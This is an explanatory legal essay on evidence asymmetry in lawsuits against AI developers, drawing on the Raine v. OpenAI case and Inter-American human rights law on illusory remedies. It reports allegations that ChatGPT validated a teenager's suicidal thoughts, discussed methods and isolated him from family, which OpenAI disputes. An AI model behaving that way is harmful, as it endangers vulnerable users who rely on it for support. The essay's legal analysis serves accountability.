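# Illusory remedies and evidence asymmetry: can people harmed by AI obtain redress when the developer holds the proof?

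## What a claimant must prove, and where the evidence is kept

A person injured by an artificial intelligence (AI) system can, in principle, sue the company that built it. Courts handle such claims mostly under the old rules that cover careless drivers and faulty appliances, which require the claimant to prove what went wrong and that it caused the injury. The developer, the company that trains the model and usually also runs it, keeps much of that proof in its own systems. This is an evidence asymmetry, meaning that one party to a dispute holds the evidence the other needs.

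Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices afterwards. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and drew him away from his family. They also say they would never have learned of ChatGPT's role without the search. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

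If Adam had deleted the chats, his parents would have had the same right to sue but only a suspicion to support their claim. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights holds that a remedy that exists on paper but cannot work in practice is illusory and does not count as a remedy. The question is whether the right to sue an AI developer is illusory in this sense when the developer holds the proof. The Court developed its rule for states, so applying it to claims against developers is an argument to test and not yet law.

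*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints against OpenAI over two days in October 2026. State attorneys general filed eight, individuals or their representatives filed four, and the last is a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

### The elements of a claim

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable company would, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Developers contest even the duty. In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To answer that argument, a claimant needs to know what OpenAI's systems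 had flagged before the shooting, and OpenAI holds that record.

A product-defect claim concerns the product itself, so a claimant can win without proving that anyone was careless. In California, where the Raines sued, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. A missing warning can also be a defect if the manufacturer knew of the danger or could have known of it from the science of the time. The claimant must then prove that the defect caused the injury. Developers may object at the outset that software is a service and falls outside these rules. The Raines plead both negligence and product defect, with separate claims for design and missing warnings under each.

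Both claims require proof of causation, which lawyers divided into two parts in suits over toxic chemicals. General causation means that an exposure can cause the injury in anyone, as Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology*, and specific causation means that it did so in this claimant. A claimant must prove both, starting with general causation. Rodricks (2006) argues that nobody can make a reasonable case that a chemical caused their disease without convincing evidence that it can cause that disease.

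To prove general causation, the Raines must show that long conversations with this system can push a vulnerable person towards suicide. To prove specific causation, they must show that Adam's conversations were what California law calls a "substantial factor" in his death. OpenAI disputes specific causation. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

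The chemical cases suggest that general causation, and not only specific causation, depends on the developer's files. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, describes three sciences that bear on causation in those cases: exposure science estimates the dose, toxicology studies the body's response to it, and epidemiology compares disease rates across groups. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a dose is probably the hours of use and the content of the answers, and the population to study is the developer's users. An outside toxicologist can buy the chemical and test it, but an outside researcher cannot compare how heavy users of one model version fared against light users, or against users of the next version, unless the developer opens its data.

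### The records a developer may hold

The table lists the main records, with the element that each helps to prove.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who else may have a copy | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log: what the user typed and the model answered | What happened; specific causation | The user, or relatives who can open the account or device | The user deletes it, or a short retention period ends |
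| Safety record: automatic flags, reviewer notes, account actions | What the developer knew; duty and breach | Usually nobody | The retention period ends |
| Model version and system instructions | Design defect; general causation, through new tests | Outside programmers with access to a similar version; readers of published rules | The developer updates or retires the model |
| Test results before release | Known dangers; breach; missing warnings | Outside testers; readers of published summaries | The developer never publishes them, or discards the raw results |
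| Internal decisions: emails, launch approvals | Breach; missing warnings | Former employees, journalists | Routine deletion of messages; fading memories |
| Training data | Where a behaviour or a copied text came from | Authors and publishers, for their own works only | The developer deletes or replaces the data set |

Conversation logs are the records a claimant is most likely to have already, and the easiest to lose. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require longer storage or the company has already removed the chat's link to the account. That last exception does not help a family, because they cannot find a chat that is no longer linked to its author. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history,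 and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Deleting the whole account starts the same 30-day period, as OpenAI explained in its response to a court's preservation order. A person in distress who wants privacy has good reason to use a temporary chat or delete a saved one, so the most important conversations may well be the ones kept for the shortest time.

Safety records can help show what the developer knew and when. The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that Adam's last photograph, which showed the means of his death, scored 0%. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside programmers, so anyone with the chats can compute similar scores later. But later scores are weaker evidence than the original records because they don't show whether the system raised an alert at the time, whether an employee looked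 at it, or what that employee decided.

A developer can also keep these records after deleting the conversations needed to interpret them. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, and it states the same periods for its business products. A claimant who sues in the fourth year might therefore obtain a high score but not the text it was based on.

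The model version is the exact trained model together with the instructions and settings that produced an answer. The Raines allege that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm in May 2024 and again on February 12, 2025, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits their theory that the February change led him to use ChatGPT more, but it fits equally well with his condition getting worse for other reasons. To test these explanations, an expert would want to run the old and new versions side by side, or check whether other users' behaviour changed in the same weeks. Both tests need OpenAI's cooperation.

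That expert may also find that the model has been withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though some business customers kept access until April 3. Programmers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. But a test through the API leaves out ChatGPT's own instructions and the memories it had stored about the user, and may run on a different version. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API, which leaves open whether the company keeps a copy. Anthropic has gone further. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least the company's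 lifetime. Its reasons concerned safety, research and the possible welfare of the models, but the promise could also help a court.

Claimants rely on what developers publish and what insiders reveal for evidence of test results and internal decisions. Citing press reports, the Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. They name ten "John Doe" employees as defendants because they do not know who made the decisions. They learned about the testing method four months after their son's death, when OpenAI published a document on its next model, GPT-5. By their account, GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5% in tests with a longer exchange. This is strong evidence if their reading of the document is right, but they have it only because OpenAI chose to publish the comparison.

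Training data is usually less important in an injury case, because a claimant can show that an answer was dangerous without tracing its source in that data. It can be central in suits over copyright or the use of children's data.

### The rules for getting evidence, and for doing without it

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which parties must hand over relevant evidence. It is broad in the United States, but judges can refuse requests whose cost is out of proportion to their value. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that courts are applying these ordinary rules to AI records. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT logs. The same judge refused to make the New York Times produce records of its own AI use, which she found irrelevant to the central issue and too costly to review.

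Broad discovery can still be slow. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them all until a new judge took over. During the pause, the parties had to keep discussing open discovery disputes in good faith but could not ask a judge to settle them. OpenAI had supported the coordination, which Matthew Raine opposed. In their petition, lawyers for other families predicted that discovery would involve terabytes of data. By August 2026, almost a year after the Raines first sued, the court had got as far as appointing the claimants' lead lawyers, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

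A protective order limits who may see disclosed evidence and how they may use it, so a judge can order disclosure of private chats or trade secrets without making them public. Such an order covered the sample of ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation, and OpenAI removed personal details first, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). The sample excluded temporary and deleted chats.

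The duty to preserve evidence requires a party to keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. For a developer, this means pausing automatic deletion. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), advises companies to build systems that can do this by user, region or product. How far the duty reaches is open to argument. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, recalled that in January 2025 she had refused to order wholesale preservation of ChatGPT's output logs and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The duty may begin too late to help individual claimants, because records deleted after 30 days can be gone before a grieving family has thought of a lawyer.

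The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact stays unproved. In civil cases the claimant usually carries it, and in American courts the claimant must show that the fact is more likely true than not. A gap in the evidence therefore tends to hurt the claimant, even if the developer caused it.

A presumption eases the claimant's burden of proof by treating a fact as proved unless the other party disproves it. Under a related California rule for defective designs, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. The claimant must still prove causation first, and that is likely to be the weakest part of a claim over harm caused by AI.

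An adverse inference is a court's conclusion that missing or withheld evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. For lost electronic records, American federal courts draw this inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit will not normally meet that condition.

Many legal systems have no broad discovery. In much of continental Europe and Latin America, a claimant who wants a document from the other side must generally identify it and persuade a judge to order its production. This is hard when the claimant does not know what the developer recorded, so presumptions and the burden of proof matter more in these systems.

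### Four ways the evidence can fail

Sometimes the victim does not know of the harm. The Raines came close to this, but they had a device to search. A person whose data an AI system exposed may never have used the system. If they don't know about the exposure, they have no reason to sue, so discovery cannot help them.

In other cases the victim knows or suspects that an AI system caused the harm, but the record is gone. The user may have deleted the chat, the retention period may have ended, or the developer may have replaced the model without keeping the old version. A disclosure order cannot recover a lost record, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof and whether the court will draw an adverse inference.

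A developer may also have the record but withhold it on grounds of privacy, secrecy or cost, or because no court with power over the company has ordered disclosure. The claimant then needs an enforceable right of access and enough money and time to use it.

Finally, a court may be unable to interpret the record even after the developer discloses it. In the Raine case, both sides have the conversations between ChatGPT and Adam Raine, whose family argues that the exchanges caused his death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected portions that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI argues that the full history proves ChatGPT did not cause the death. The transcripts alone may not settle the dispute, because they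 do not show what Adam would have done if the model had answered differently.

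## The Inter-American rule that a remedy must not be illusory

Since the 1980s, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been working out what makes a right to sue illusory. People in every country lose lawsuits for lack of evidence, and losing does not by itself make the right illusory.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights sits in San José, Costa Rica, and interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty. It decides cases against states that have ratified the Convention and separately accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It also issues advisory opinions, which explain the treaty without deciding a dispute. Individuals petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a separate body. Only the Commission or a state can then take the matter to the Court (Manrique Giacomán, 2025, *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*).

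Article 1(1) of the Convention obliges states to respect the rights it contains and to ensure that everyone under their jurisdiction can exercise them. Article 25 gives everyone a right to "simple and prompt recourse", or any other effective recourse, to a court against violations of their fundamental rights under the Convention, the constitution or ordinary law. Article 8 governs the procedure and requires a hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal, in civil as well as criminal cases.

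### What makes a remedy illusory

In 1986 Uruguay asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights which judicial guarantees a government must keep in force during a state of emergency. The Court answered in *Judicial Guarantees in States of Emergency* (OC-9/87, 1987). Paragraph 24 contains the rule on illusory remedies, and the Court added that its conclusions generally hold in normal times too.

Under that paragraph, the lack of an effective remedy is itself a violation of the Convention, separate from the harm over which the victim went to court. A state does not meet its obligation merely by providing for a remedy in its constitution or a statute, because the remedy must be "truly effective" in establishing whether a violation has occurred and in providing redress. A remedy can prove illusory because of general conditions in the country, or "even in the particular circumstances of a given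 case".

A court can fail at either of the two tasks alone. Even with full power to award damages, it fails at the first if it cannot find out what happened, and evidence asymmetry threatens that task most. The rule's reference to a given case matters just as much, because it means a remedy can be illusory for one claimant even where the court system is sound. Otherwise, anyone who called a remedy illusory would have to show that the country's courts were failing in general, which would be hopeless where judges are independent and well funded.

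The Court said a remedy may be illusory when, for example, judges lack the independence to decide impartially or the means to carry out their judgments, when a decision takes unjustifiably long, or when the alleged victim "for any reason" cannot get access to a remedy. None of these examples is about missing evidence. They are only illustrations, and the last is open-ended, so the rule could cover a case in which the proof is out of reach. But a family that gets a full hearing and loses because nobody can produce a log has had access to a court in the ordinary sense, so calling that remedy illusory would extend the rule beyond the Court's examples.

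### Proof that only the state could supply

The Court dealt with inaccessible proof the following year, in a case against Honduras. Heavily armed men in civilian clothes had seized Manfredo Velásquez, a university student, in a car park in the capital, Tegucigalpa, on September 12, 1981, three days after Honduras accepted the Court's jurisdiction. They drove him away in a car without number plates. The police and security forces denied holding him. His relatives and others brought two criminal complaints and three petitions for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge orders the authorities to produce a prisoner, but none of these led to him.

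Honduras argued that these remedies were available and that the family had not used them properly. It also said that a habeas corpus petition had to name the place of detention and the authority responsible. In the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the judges answered that a petition with such a requirement could not find a person whom officials were holding in secret, since nobody outside would know where he was. This part of the judgment is less famous than the part on proof, but it may be the closer parallel to a claim against an AI developer. The remedy failed because it required the petitioner to state at the outset a fact that only the other side knew. (American procedure is more forgiving here, since it let the Raines sue employees they could not name.)

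The Commission, as the accuser, in principle had to prove its case. It had no document recording the arrest and no body. Witnesses described between 100 and 150 disappearances from 1981 to 1984, most following a similar pattern, and a former prisoner said that a man in the next room had moaned, given his name as Manfredo Velásquez and asked for help. The Court accepted that the Commission could prove its case in two stages, first by showing that officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and then by linking this disappearance to the practice, if necessary through circumstantial evidence. The Commission had argued that otherwise nobody could prove a disappearance, because the people responsible tried to destroy the evidence.

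Paragraph 135 contains the rule most relevant to evidence asymmetry. In human rights proceedings, a state cannot defend itself by citing the complainant's failure to present evidence that the complainant could obtain only with the state's cooperation. The reason, given in paragraph 136, is that the state controls the means of checking what happened on its territory, and the Commission cannot investigate there unless the state lets it.

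The Court had two grounds for relaxing the ordinary demands of proof, and the second applies better to AI than the first. The first was concealment, because a government that makes people disappear intends to leave no trace. Developers mostly lose records through routine deletion, and it would be unfair to treat that as a cover-up without further evidence. The second was the state's control of the evidence. A developer controls its servers at least as completely as Honduras controlled its barracks, whether or not it has anything to hide.

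Honduras offered no evidence on the substance of the case, and the Court said it could treat silence or evasive answers as an admission unless the record indicated otherwise. It still weighed all the evidence before finding Honduras responsible. It had also asked for more evidence, including an organisational chart of Battalion 316, the army unit that witnesses connected to the kidnappings. Honduras pleaded state security and offered the battalion commander's testimony behind closed doors. The Court then heard military officers in a closed session that both parties attended, rather than excusing them from testifying. A protective order similarly lets a court take evidence containing trade secrets or private chats while limiting who can see it.

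Scholars disagree about how far the case shifted the burden of proof. Some call it a reversal, but Manrique Giacomán argues that it was a transfer, because the victim's side had to prove the practice and the similar circumstances before Honduras had to disprove its responsibility. Juan Méndez, one of the lawyers who worked on the case for the family, told him the same in an interview. Weaver describes the same two stages in *Who Shall Bear This Burden?* but notes that the Court has never expressly presented them as a shift in the burden. Weaver also cites a treatise reporting that the Court has not used them in recent disappearance cases, and points to an older source for the idea, *Bleier v. Uruguay* (1982). There, the United Nations Human Rights Committee reasoned that the complainant could not carry the burden alone when the two sides had unequal access to the evidence and the state often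 held it all.

The transfer reading fits the judgment better and is less generous to claimants. Someone suing a developer could not rely on Velásquez alone. They would also have to prove an equivalent of the practice established in that case and show some link to their own. Thirteen lawsuits in two days would not prove such a practice, because complaints are only allegations. OpenAI's published test results, which according to the Raines show weaker refusals in longer conversations, come closer to doing so.

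### When a private party causes the harm

Paragraph 135 concerns what a state may argue before an international court, so the rule does not bind OpenAI, which is not a state. The rule could affect a private developer only through the state's own duty to provide a remedy when one private party harms another.

The Velásquez judgment already contained that duty in outline. A state can be responsible for a private person's act if it fails to take due care to prevent the violation or to respond to it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights developed the point for companies in *Miskito Divers v. Honduras* (2021). The Miskito are an indigenous people on the border of Honduras and Nicaragua, and many of their young men dive for lobster for commercial fishing boats. According to Pan American Health Organization figures that the Court cited, 97 per cent of some 9,000 divers had suffered a form of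 decompression illness, and 4,200 had a partial or total disability. The boats supplied poor equipment and no training. The case concerned 42 victims: 34 injured by deep dives, 12 of them fatally; seven who died in a boat fire; and a 16-year-old whom a boat owner abandoned at sea in a canoe as punishment.

Honduras had adopted diving safety regulations in 2001, which the Court found adequate as written, but the state had failed to inspect the boats. The Court then set out general standards, under which states must prevent human rights violations by private companies and investigate, punish and repair those that occur. States must remove legal and administrative barriers to justice, and address the cultural, social, physical and financial barriers that keep vulnerable groups from using the courts. They must also adopt measures to hold transnational companies accountable for violations in their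 territory.

That last duty makes the judgment attractive to anyone with a claim against a foreign AI company, but there are reasons for caution. The Court stressed that a state does not answer for everything private parties do, and that each case depends on its circumstances. Its list of barriers does not mention evidence. Honduras had also settled and accepted responsibility, and both sides asked the Court to set out standards for business, so nobody argued before the judges that the standards went too far. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Miskito divers* describes the ruling as the first in which the Court set business and human rights standards under the Convention. The Court had already applied the duty to supervise dangerous private activities in 2020, to a fireworks factory in Brazil.

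A European case more clearly supports the idea that a state can be at fault when the opposing party is private. In *Case of Airey v. Ireland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that the European Convention guarantees rights that are practical and effective, not "theoretical or illusory". ESCR-Net's *Airey v. Ireland* recounts that Mrs Airey wanted a judicial separation from a husband who physically abused her, but could not afford a lawyer. Irish law allowed her to go to court without one, but the judges considered that impossible in practice. The government introduced civil legal aid in 1980, according to the Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland*.

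Ireland violated Mrs Airey's rights by maintaining a court that she could not use, although it had not beaten her itself. Her obstacle was money, and for a person harmed by AI it may be a missing log, but both have a right on paper and lack something they need to exercise it. The European judges required legal aid only where a person could not do without it. A comparable duty on evidence would presumably cover only the records that a claimant cannot do without, and not every file that might help.

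### The argument for AI, premise by premise

With these cases in place, the argument that a claim against an AI developer can be illusory runs as follows.

1. The harm affects a right that the state must protect with a judicial remedy, even when a private company caused it.
2. The remedy must be able, in practice, to establish whether a violation occurred and to provide redress.
3. Some claimants cannot establish what happened without records that only the developer holds.
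4. The law gives those claimants no workable way to obtain the records, and no rule that makes up for their absence.
5. For those claimants the remedy is therefore illusory, and the state has breached the Convention.

A death or serious injury plainly affects the rights to life and personal integrity, and the Convention gives children additional protection. A leak of medical data affects privacy. Someone who lost money because a chatbot misread a spreadsheet has a civil claim, so Article 8 entitles them to a fair hearing, but it is doubtful that they can point to a fundamental right under Article 25. The Convention defines a person as a human being, so companies, such as a newspaper publisher suing over its articles, cannot rely on it for their own rights. Where a fundamental right is at stake, the developer's private status is less of a problem than it first appears, because the complaint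 is about the state's own procedural law. The claimant does not have to attribute the chatbot's answers to the government.

The Inter-American Court has said for decades that a remedy must not be illusory. This does not entitle anyone to win, as developers and governments can rightly object. In the Velásquez case, the Court said that an unfavourable result does not by itself show that a remedy was ineffective, and that it would not rashly presume that a state had failed to provide an effective remedy.

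The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Castañeda Gutman v. Mexico* (2008) illustrates the distinction. Jorge Castañeda tried to register as an independent candidate for the Mexican presidency. The electoral authority refused because only political parties could nominate candidates. He brought an amparo, the Mexican procedure for protecting constitutional rights, but the courts held that it did not extend to electoral matters. Mexico argued that he should have gone to the Electoral Tribunal. But that tribunal could not set aside an electoral law as unconstitutional, and a person in his position could use it only if a party had nominated him, which was the requirement he was challenging. Only parties, legislators and the prosecutor general could use the one procedure for striking down an electoral law. The Court found a violation of Article 25 because he had no access to a court that could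 decide his claim, even though it went on to hold that requiring a party's nomination did not violate his right to stand.

The same distinction answers the objection in an AI case. A family has had an effective remedy if a judge examines the conversations and safety records and concludes that the chatbot did not cause the death. But if the judge dismisses the claim because the records are unavailable, nobody has established whether a violation occurred. One such dismissal would not show that the remedy was illusory, because every legal system has burden of proof rules for these situations and the Court accepts that states may set conditions for using a remedy. A claimant would have to show that the evidence was missing because of how the law distributes access to it, rather than through ordinary bad luck.

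How much a claimant depends on the developer's records is a question of fact, and the answer differs between claimants. The Raines, who have the conversations, depend on OpenAI only for the rest of their proof, while a person whose data leaked from a system they never used may depend on the developer for all of it. The claimant must also show that the missing record could decide the case. If an expert with every log and model version still could not say whether the conversations caused the harm, the obstacle would be scientific uncertainty, and access to more files would not remove it. The Inter-American Court addressed proof of complex harm in its 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency.

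Most of the disagreement is likely to be about whether the claimant had another way round the problem. In the Castañeda case, the Court accepted that a state may limit one remedy if it offers another of similar scope, and it found a violation only after examining the alternatives. Someone harmed by AI would have to do the same with disclosure orders, presumptions, adverse inferences and any public investigation.

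In the United States that will often be difficult, because discovery is broad. The reason the Court gave in paragraph 136 is also weaker there. The Commission had no power to search a Honduran barracks, whereas a judge in San Francisco can order OpenAI to produce documents and punish it for refusing. If the judge uses those powers in time, control of the evidence no longer decides the case. The Court's reasoning is stronger when the developer is abroad and beyond the judge's power, when the records are already gone, or when the claimant cannot afford to litigate disclosure. Delay could also matter, since the Court included it among its examples of illusory remedies.

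The state might also collect the evidence itself. In the Velásquez case the Court held that, whoever is responsible for a violation of Convention rights, the investigation must not depend on the initiative of the victim's family or on the proof they offer. By obtaining a developer's records and sharing the findings, a prosecutor or regulator could give the injured person the kind of evidence that private discovery provides elsewhere. A country with neither private discovery nor such investigations would be the clearest case of a breach.

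If the premises hold, the state would be in breach, but that breach would not make the developer liable to the claimant. Article 2 of the Convention requires states to adapt their domestic law to make rights effective, and the Court usually leaves them some choice in how to do so. A disclosure duty, a presumption, or a rule that developers keep certain records for longer might be enough.

Paragraph 135 would matter less in such a case than its wording suggests. If an injured user in Mexico petitioned against Mexico, the government could truthfully say that it did not have OpenAI's logs either. The rule covers evidence that the state could supply by cooperating, so it would probably cover only evidence that Mexican authorities could have obtained but did not try to get.

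### Companies and countries outside the Court's reach

The Court determines the responsibility of states, as it reaffirmed in the Miskito case, so nobody can bring OpenAI or any other company before it. A ruling against Mexico or Colombia might change the law under which later claimants sue, but it would not order a developer to hand over a log or pay compensation.

National judges offer a more direct route. The Court requires all authorities in states party to the Convention to interpret domestic law in line with it, a duty it calls control of conventionality. A judge in one of those states could therefore draw on the Velásquez reasoning when deciding which side should be disadvantaged by the lack of a record that only the developer could have kept. The judge would be reasoning by analogy, since paragraph 135 is about claims against governments, and how far the analogy could be applied would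 depend on national rules about the burden of proof.

A more serious limit is that the American Convention on Human Rights binds only the countries that have ratified it. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, and Canada has not signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, and the main lawsuits against OpenAI are in American courts, so the Convention does not bind the country where most of the evidence is. The legal argument is strongest in Latin America, where the Convention binds most countries, but broad discovery is rare there and a judge may have no practical power over a company in California.

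The inter-American system offers weaker protection in the United States and Canada. Both belong to the Organization of American States, and the Commission can examine petitions against any member under the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. Article XVIII gives every person the right to go to court to ensure respect for their legal rights. The Court held in 1989, and repeated in the Miskito judgment, that the Declaration contains and defines the human rights that the organisation's Charter refers to. The United States maintains that the Declaration is not legally binding on it.

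The Commission has applied Article XVIII against the United States in a case where a private person caused the original harm. In 2011 it found violations in the case of Jessica Lenahan, whose estranged husband had taken her three daughters in Colorado in 1999. The police did not enforce a restraining order against him, and the girls died. The Commission recommended, among other things, a serious investigation into how they had died. It cannot enforce its findings or take a case against the United States to the Court.

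A petition would also come late, because the Commission normally requires people to finish with the national courts first, unless those courts' remedies are ineffective or unreasonably slow. The Raines' case was still at an early stage in August 2026, so they would need to show one of those exceptions to petition now. Even a successful petition would produce a finding about American procedure years after the retention periods for most of the relevant records had ended.

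The Court does not appear to have applied its rule on illusory remedies to an AI developer. Work on Inter-American standards and AI has concentrated on governments. In 2024, for example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, published a framework for judging how Latin American states use AI in decisions that affect people's rights. The Convention applies directly to state bodies, so if a ministry refuses someone a benefit because of a computer-generated score and will not explain it, the Court's rule on evidence can be applied without analogy. The rule applies less directly if the ministry bought the system and the supplier kept the records. The state would still have to answer for the decision, but whether it could explain the decision might depend on what it had required the supplier to keep and disclose.

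## The 2025 climate opinion and proof of complex harm

In January 2023 Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what states owe to people whose rights climate change threatens. The Court adopted its answer, Advisory Opinion OC-32/25, on May 29, 2025 and published it on July 3. Most of its 200-odd pages cover emissions, adaptation plans and the protection of nature, but paragraphs 540 to 560 cover access to justice. They are the Court's fullest recent treatment of how to prove a harm when the other side has the information, a difficulty the Velásquez family also faced. The harm in climate cases is also technically complex, as it is in many claims against AI developers.

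The Court started from the general rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy in Articles 8 and 25 of the American Convention. CEJIL, a human rights organisation that promoted the request for the opinion and wants claimants to use it, explains the passage in *Access to Justice and Effective Remedies in the Context of Climate Litigation* (2026). According to this guide, the Court urged states to consider specialised environmental tribunals, to train judges in climate science, and to provide free legal help to affected people who cannot afford to sue. It also said that judges should interpret procedural rules in the way that most helps people bring a claim (the *pro actione* principle) and let claimants correct minor defects. People who live abroad must be able to sue in the country where the damage began.

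The Court also called for prompt proceedings, because delay can amount to a denial of justice when damage is irreversible or accumulates. In a claim against an AI developer, the irreversible loss during a delay is often of evidence.

### Why ordinary rules of evidence can block a claim

Under ordinary rules, someone who lost their house in a flood would have to trace the damage back through the storm and the global climate to particular emissions. In paragraph 552 the Court warned that traditional rules of evidence can become an "unjustified obstacle to effective access to justice" in such cases. CEJIL lists four reasons: the subject is technically complex, the causal link is hard to prove by traditional methods, some of the science is uncertain, and the parties have unequal access to information. Access is most unequal when the opponent is a government or a large polluting company.

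The Court told judges to interpret the rules flexibly, in line with several principles, two of which bear directly on evidence asymmetry. Availability of evidence means, roughly, that the party better placed to produce a piece of evidence should produce it. Procedural cooperation means that both sides must help the court find out what happened, even where the answer may hurt them. Under a related technique, which Latin American lawyers call the dynamic burden of proof, a judge assigns the burden of proving a particular fact to whichever party can do so more easily.

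According to the official summary of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), this flexibility calls for a "specific assessment of any potential asymmetries between the parties". Judges should then take suitable measures, such as reversing the burden of proof. In the Velásquez case, the Court had relaxed the requirements of proof in its own proceedings against a state. Here it was telling national judges how to handle cases between unequal parties in their own courts, where the defendant may be a company.

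### What the Court presumed about causation

Paragraph 553 goes further by requiring States to presume that greenhouse gas emissions degrade the climate system and that this degradation creates "risks for natural systems and people". The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD, 2025), an environmental organisation, describes the presumption as the Court's response to the difficulty of proving direct causation.

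The presumption does not connect one company's emissions to one person's flooded house, and its second link extends only to risks, not to injuries. In the terms used in the toxic chemical cases, the Court presumed something like general causation. Claimants still have to deal with specific causation, with help from the flexible rules and perhaps from a reversed burden under paragraph 554. A family in the Raines' position would most need help with specific causation, because that is what OpenAI disputes.

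In paragraph 555, the Court said that states must guarantee access to suitable evidence, and it singled out satellite evidence. Because many countries and communities lack the technology, states must also "activate cooperation mechanisms in the area of technology transfer". Satellites are valuable to claimants partly because they can record a cleared forest or a methane leak without the polluter's permission.

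### The judges who disagreed

Four judges voted for the operative paragraph on access to justice, and three voted partially against it. Court President Nancy Hernández López and Judges Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg wrote partial dissents to the opinion. The vote covered access to justice as a whole, so it does not show that all three objected to the rules on proof.

The Court's president, Hernández López (2025), objected to reversing the burden of proof across the board. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, she accepted that environmental disputes involve structural inequality and scientific complexity, and she praised the Court's earlier work on both. But she thought a general reversal could weaken the certainty that a judicial decision needs and invite unfounded claims. She preferred a dynamic burden that judges would apply case by case, giving strict reasons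 based on the concrete evidence.

Two earlier cases supported her point. Representatives of the U'wa, an indigenous people in Colombia, argued that the lack of environmental impact studies disadvantaged them when they tried to annul concession contracts on their land. The Court rejected the argument in 2024 because they had not shown concretely how the missing studies amounted to discrimination in those proceedings. In a case brought by the Rama and Kriol peoples, Nicaragua was better placed to supply information but did not supply it, and it prevented the judges from visiting the area. The Court refused to let Nicaragua benefit from this and decided the case on the available evidence.

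The two sides may be closer on the burden of proof than the vote suggests. The majority asked for a specific assessment of the asymmetry and offered reversal as an example of what a judge might do, which is close to a dynamic burden. The two sides disagree more deeply about causation. Hernández López argued that climate change is global and has many causes, so an automatic presumption could violate due process and place disproportionate burdens on particular actors. She would have allowed circumstantial evidence and strong probabilistic evidence instead. She also supported using satellite evidence but rejected any compulsory transfer of technology.

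Her position is useful to people with claims against AI developers because it is cautious. If even the most sceptical reading of paragraphs 552 to 555 lets a judge place the burden of proof on the party holding the evidence, a claimant can ask for that without relying on the majority's bolder rule.

### La Oroya and proof of exposure

The Court had already avoided part of the causation problem in *Inhabitants of La Oroya v. Peru* (2023). La Oroya is a town in the Peruvian Andes where a smelter began processing metals in 1922. The state ran the smelter from 1974 until 1997, when it sold the plant to a subsidiary of the American company Doe Run. Eighty residents complained of pollution by lead, arsenic, cadmium and sulphur dioxide.

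The Court did not require each resident to prove that the smelter had caused their illness. To hold Peru responsible for violating the right to health, it needed only to establish that the pollutants posed a significant risk, that the residents had lived with dangerous exposure to them, and that Peru had failed in its duty to prevent that exposure. It may be impossible to determine whether lead made a particular child ill, because many illnesses have several possible causes. But a blood test can show whether the child had absorbed lead, and health surveys had found high lead levels in the town's children.

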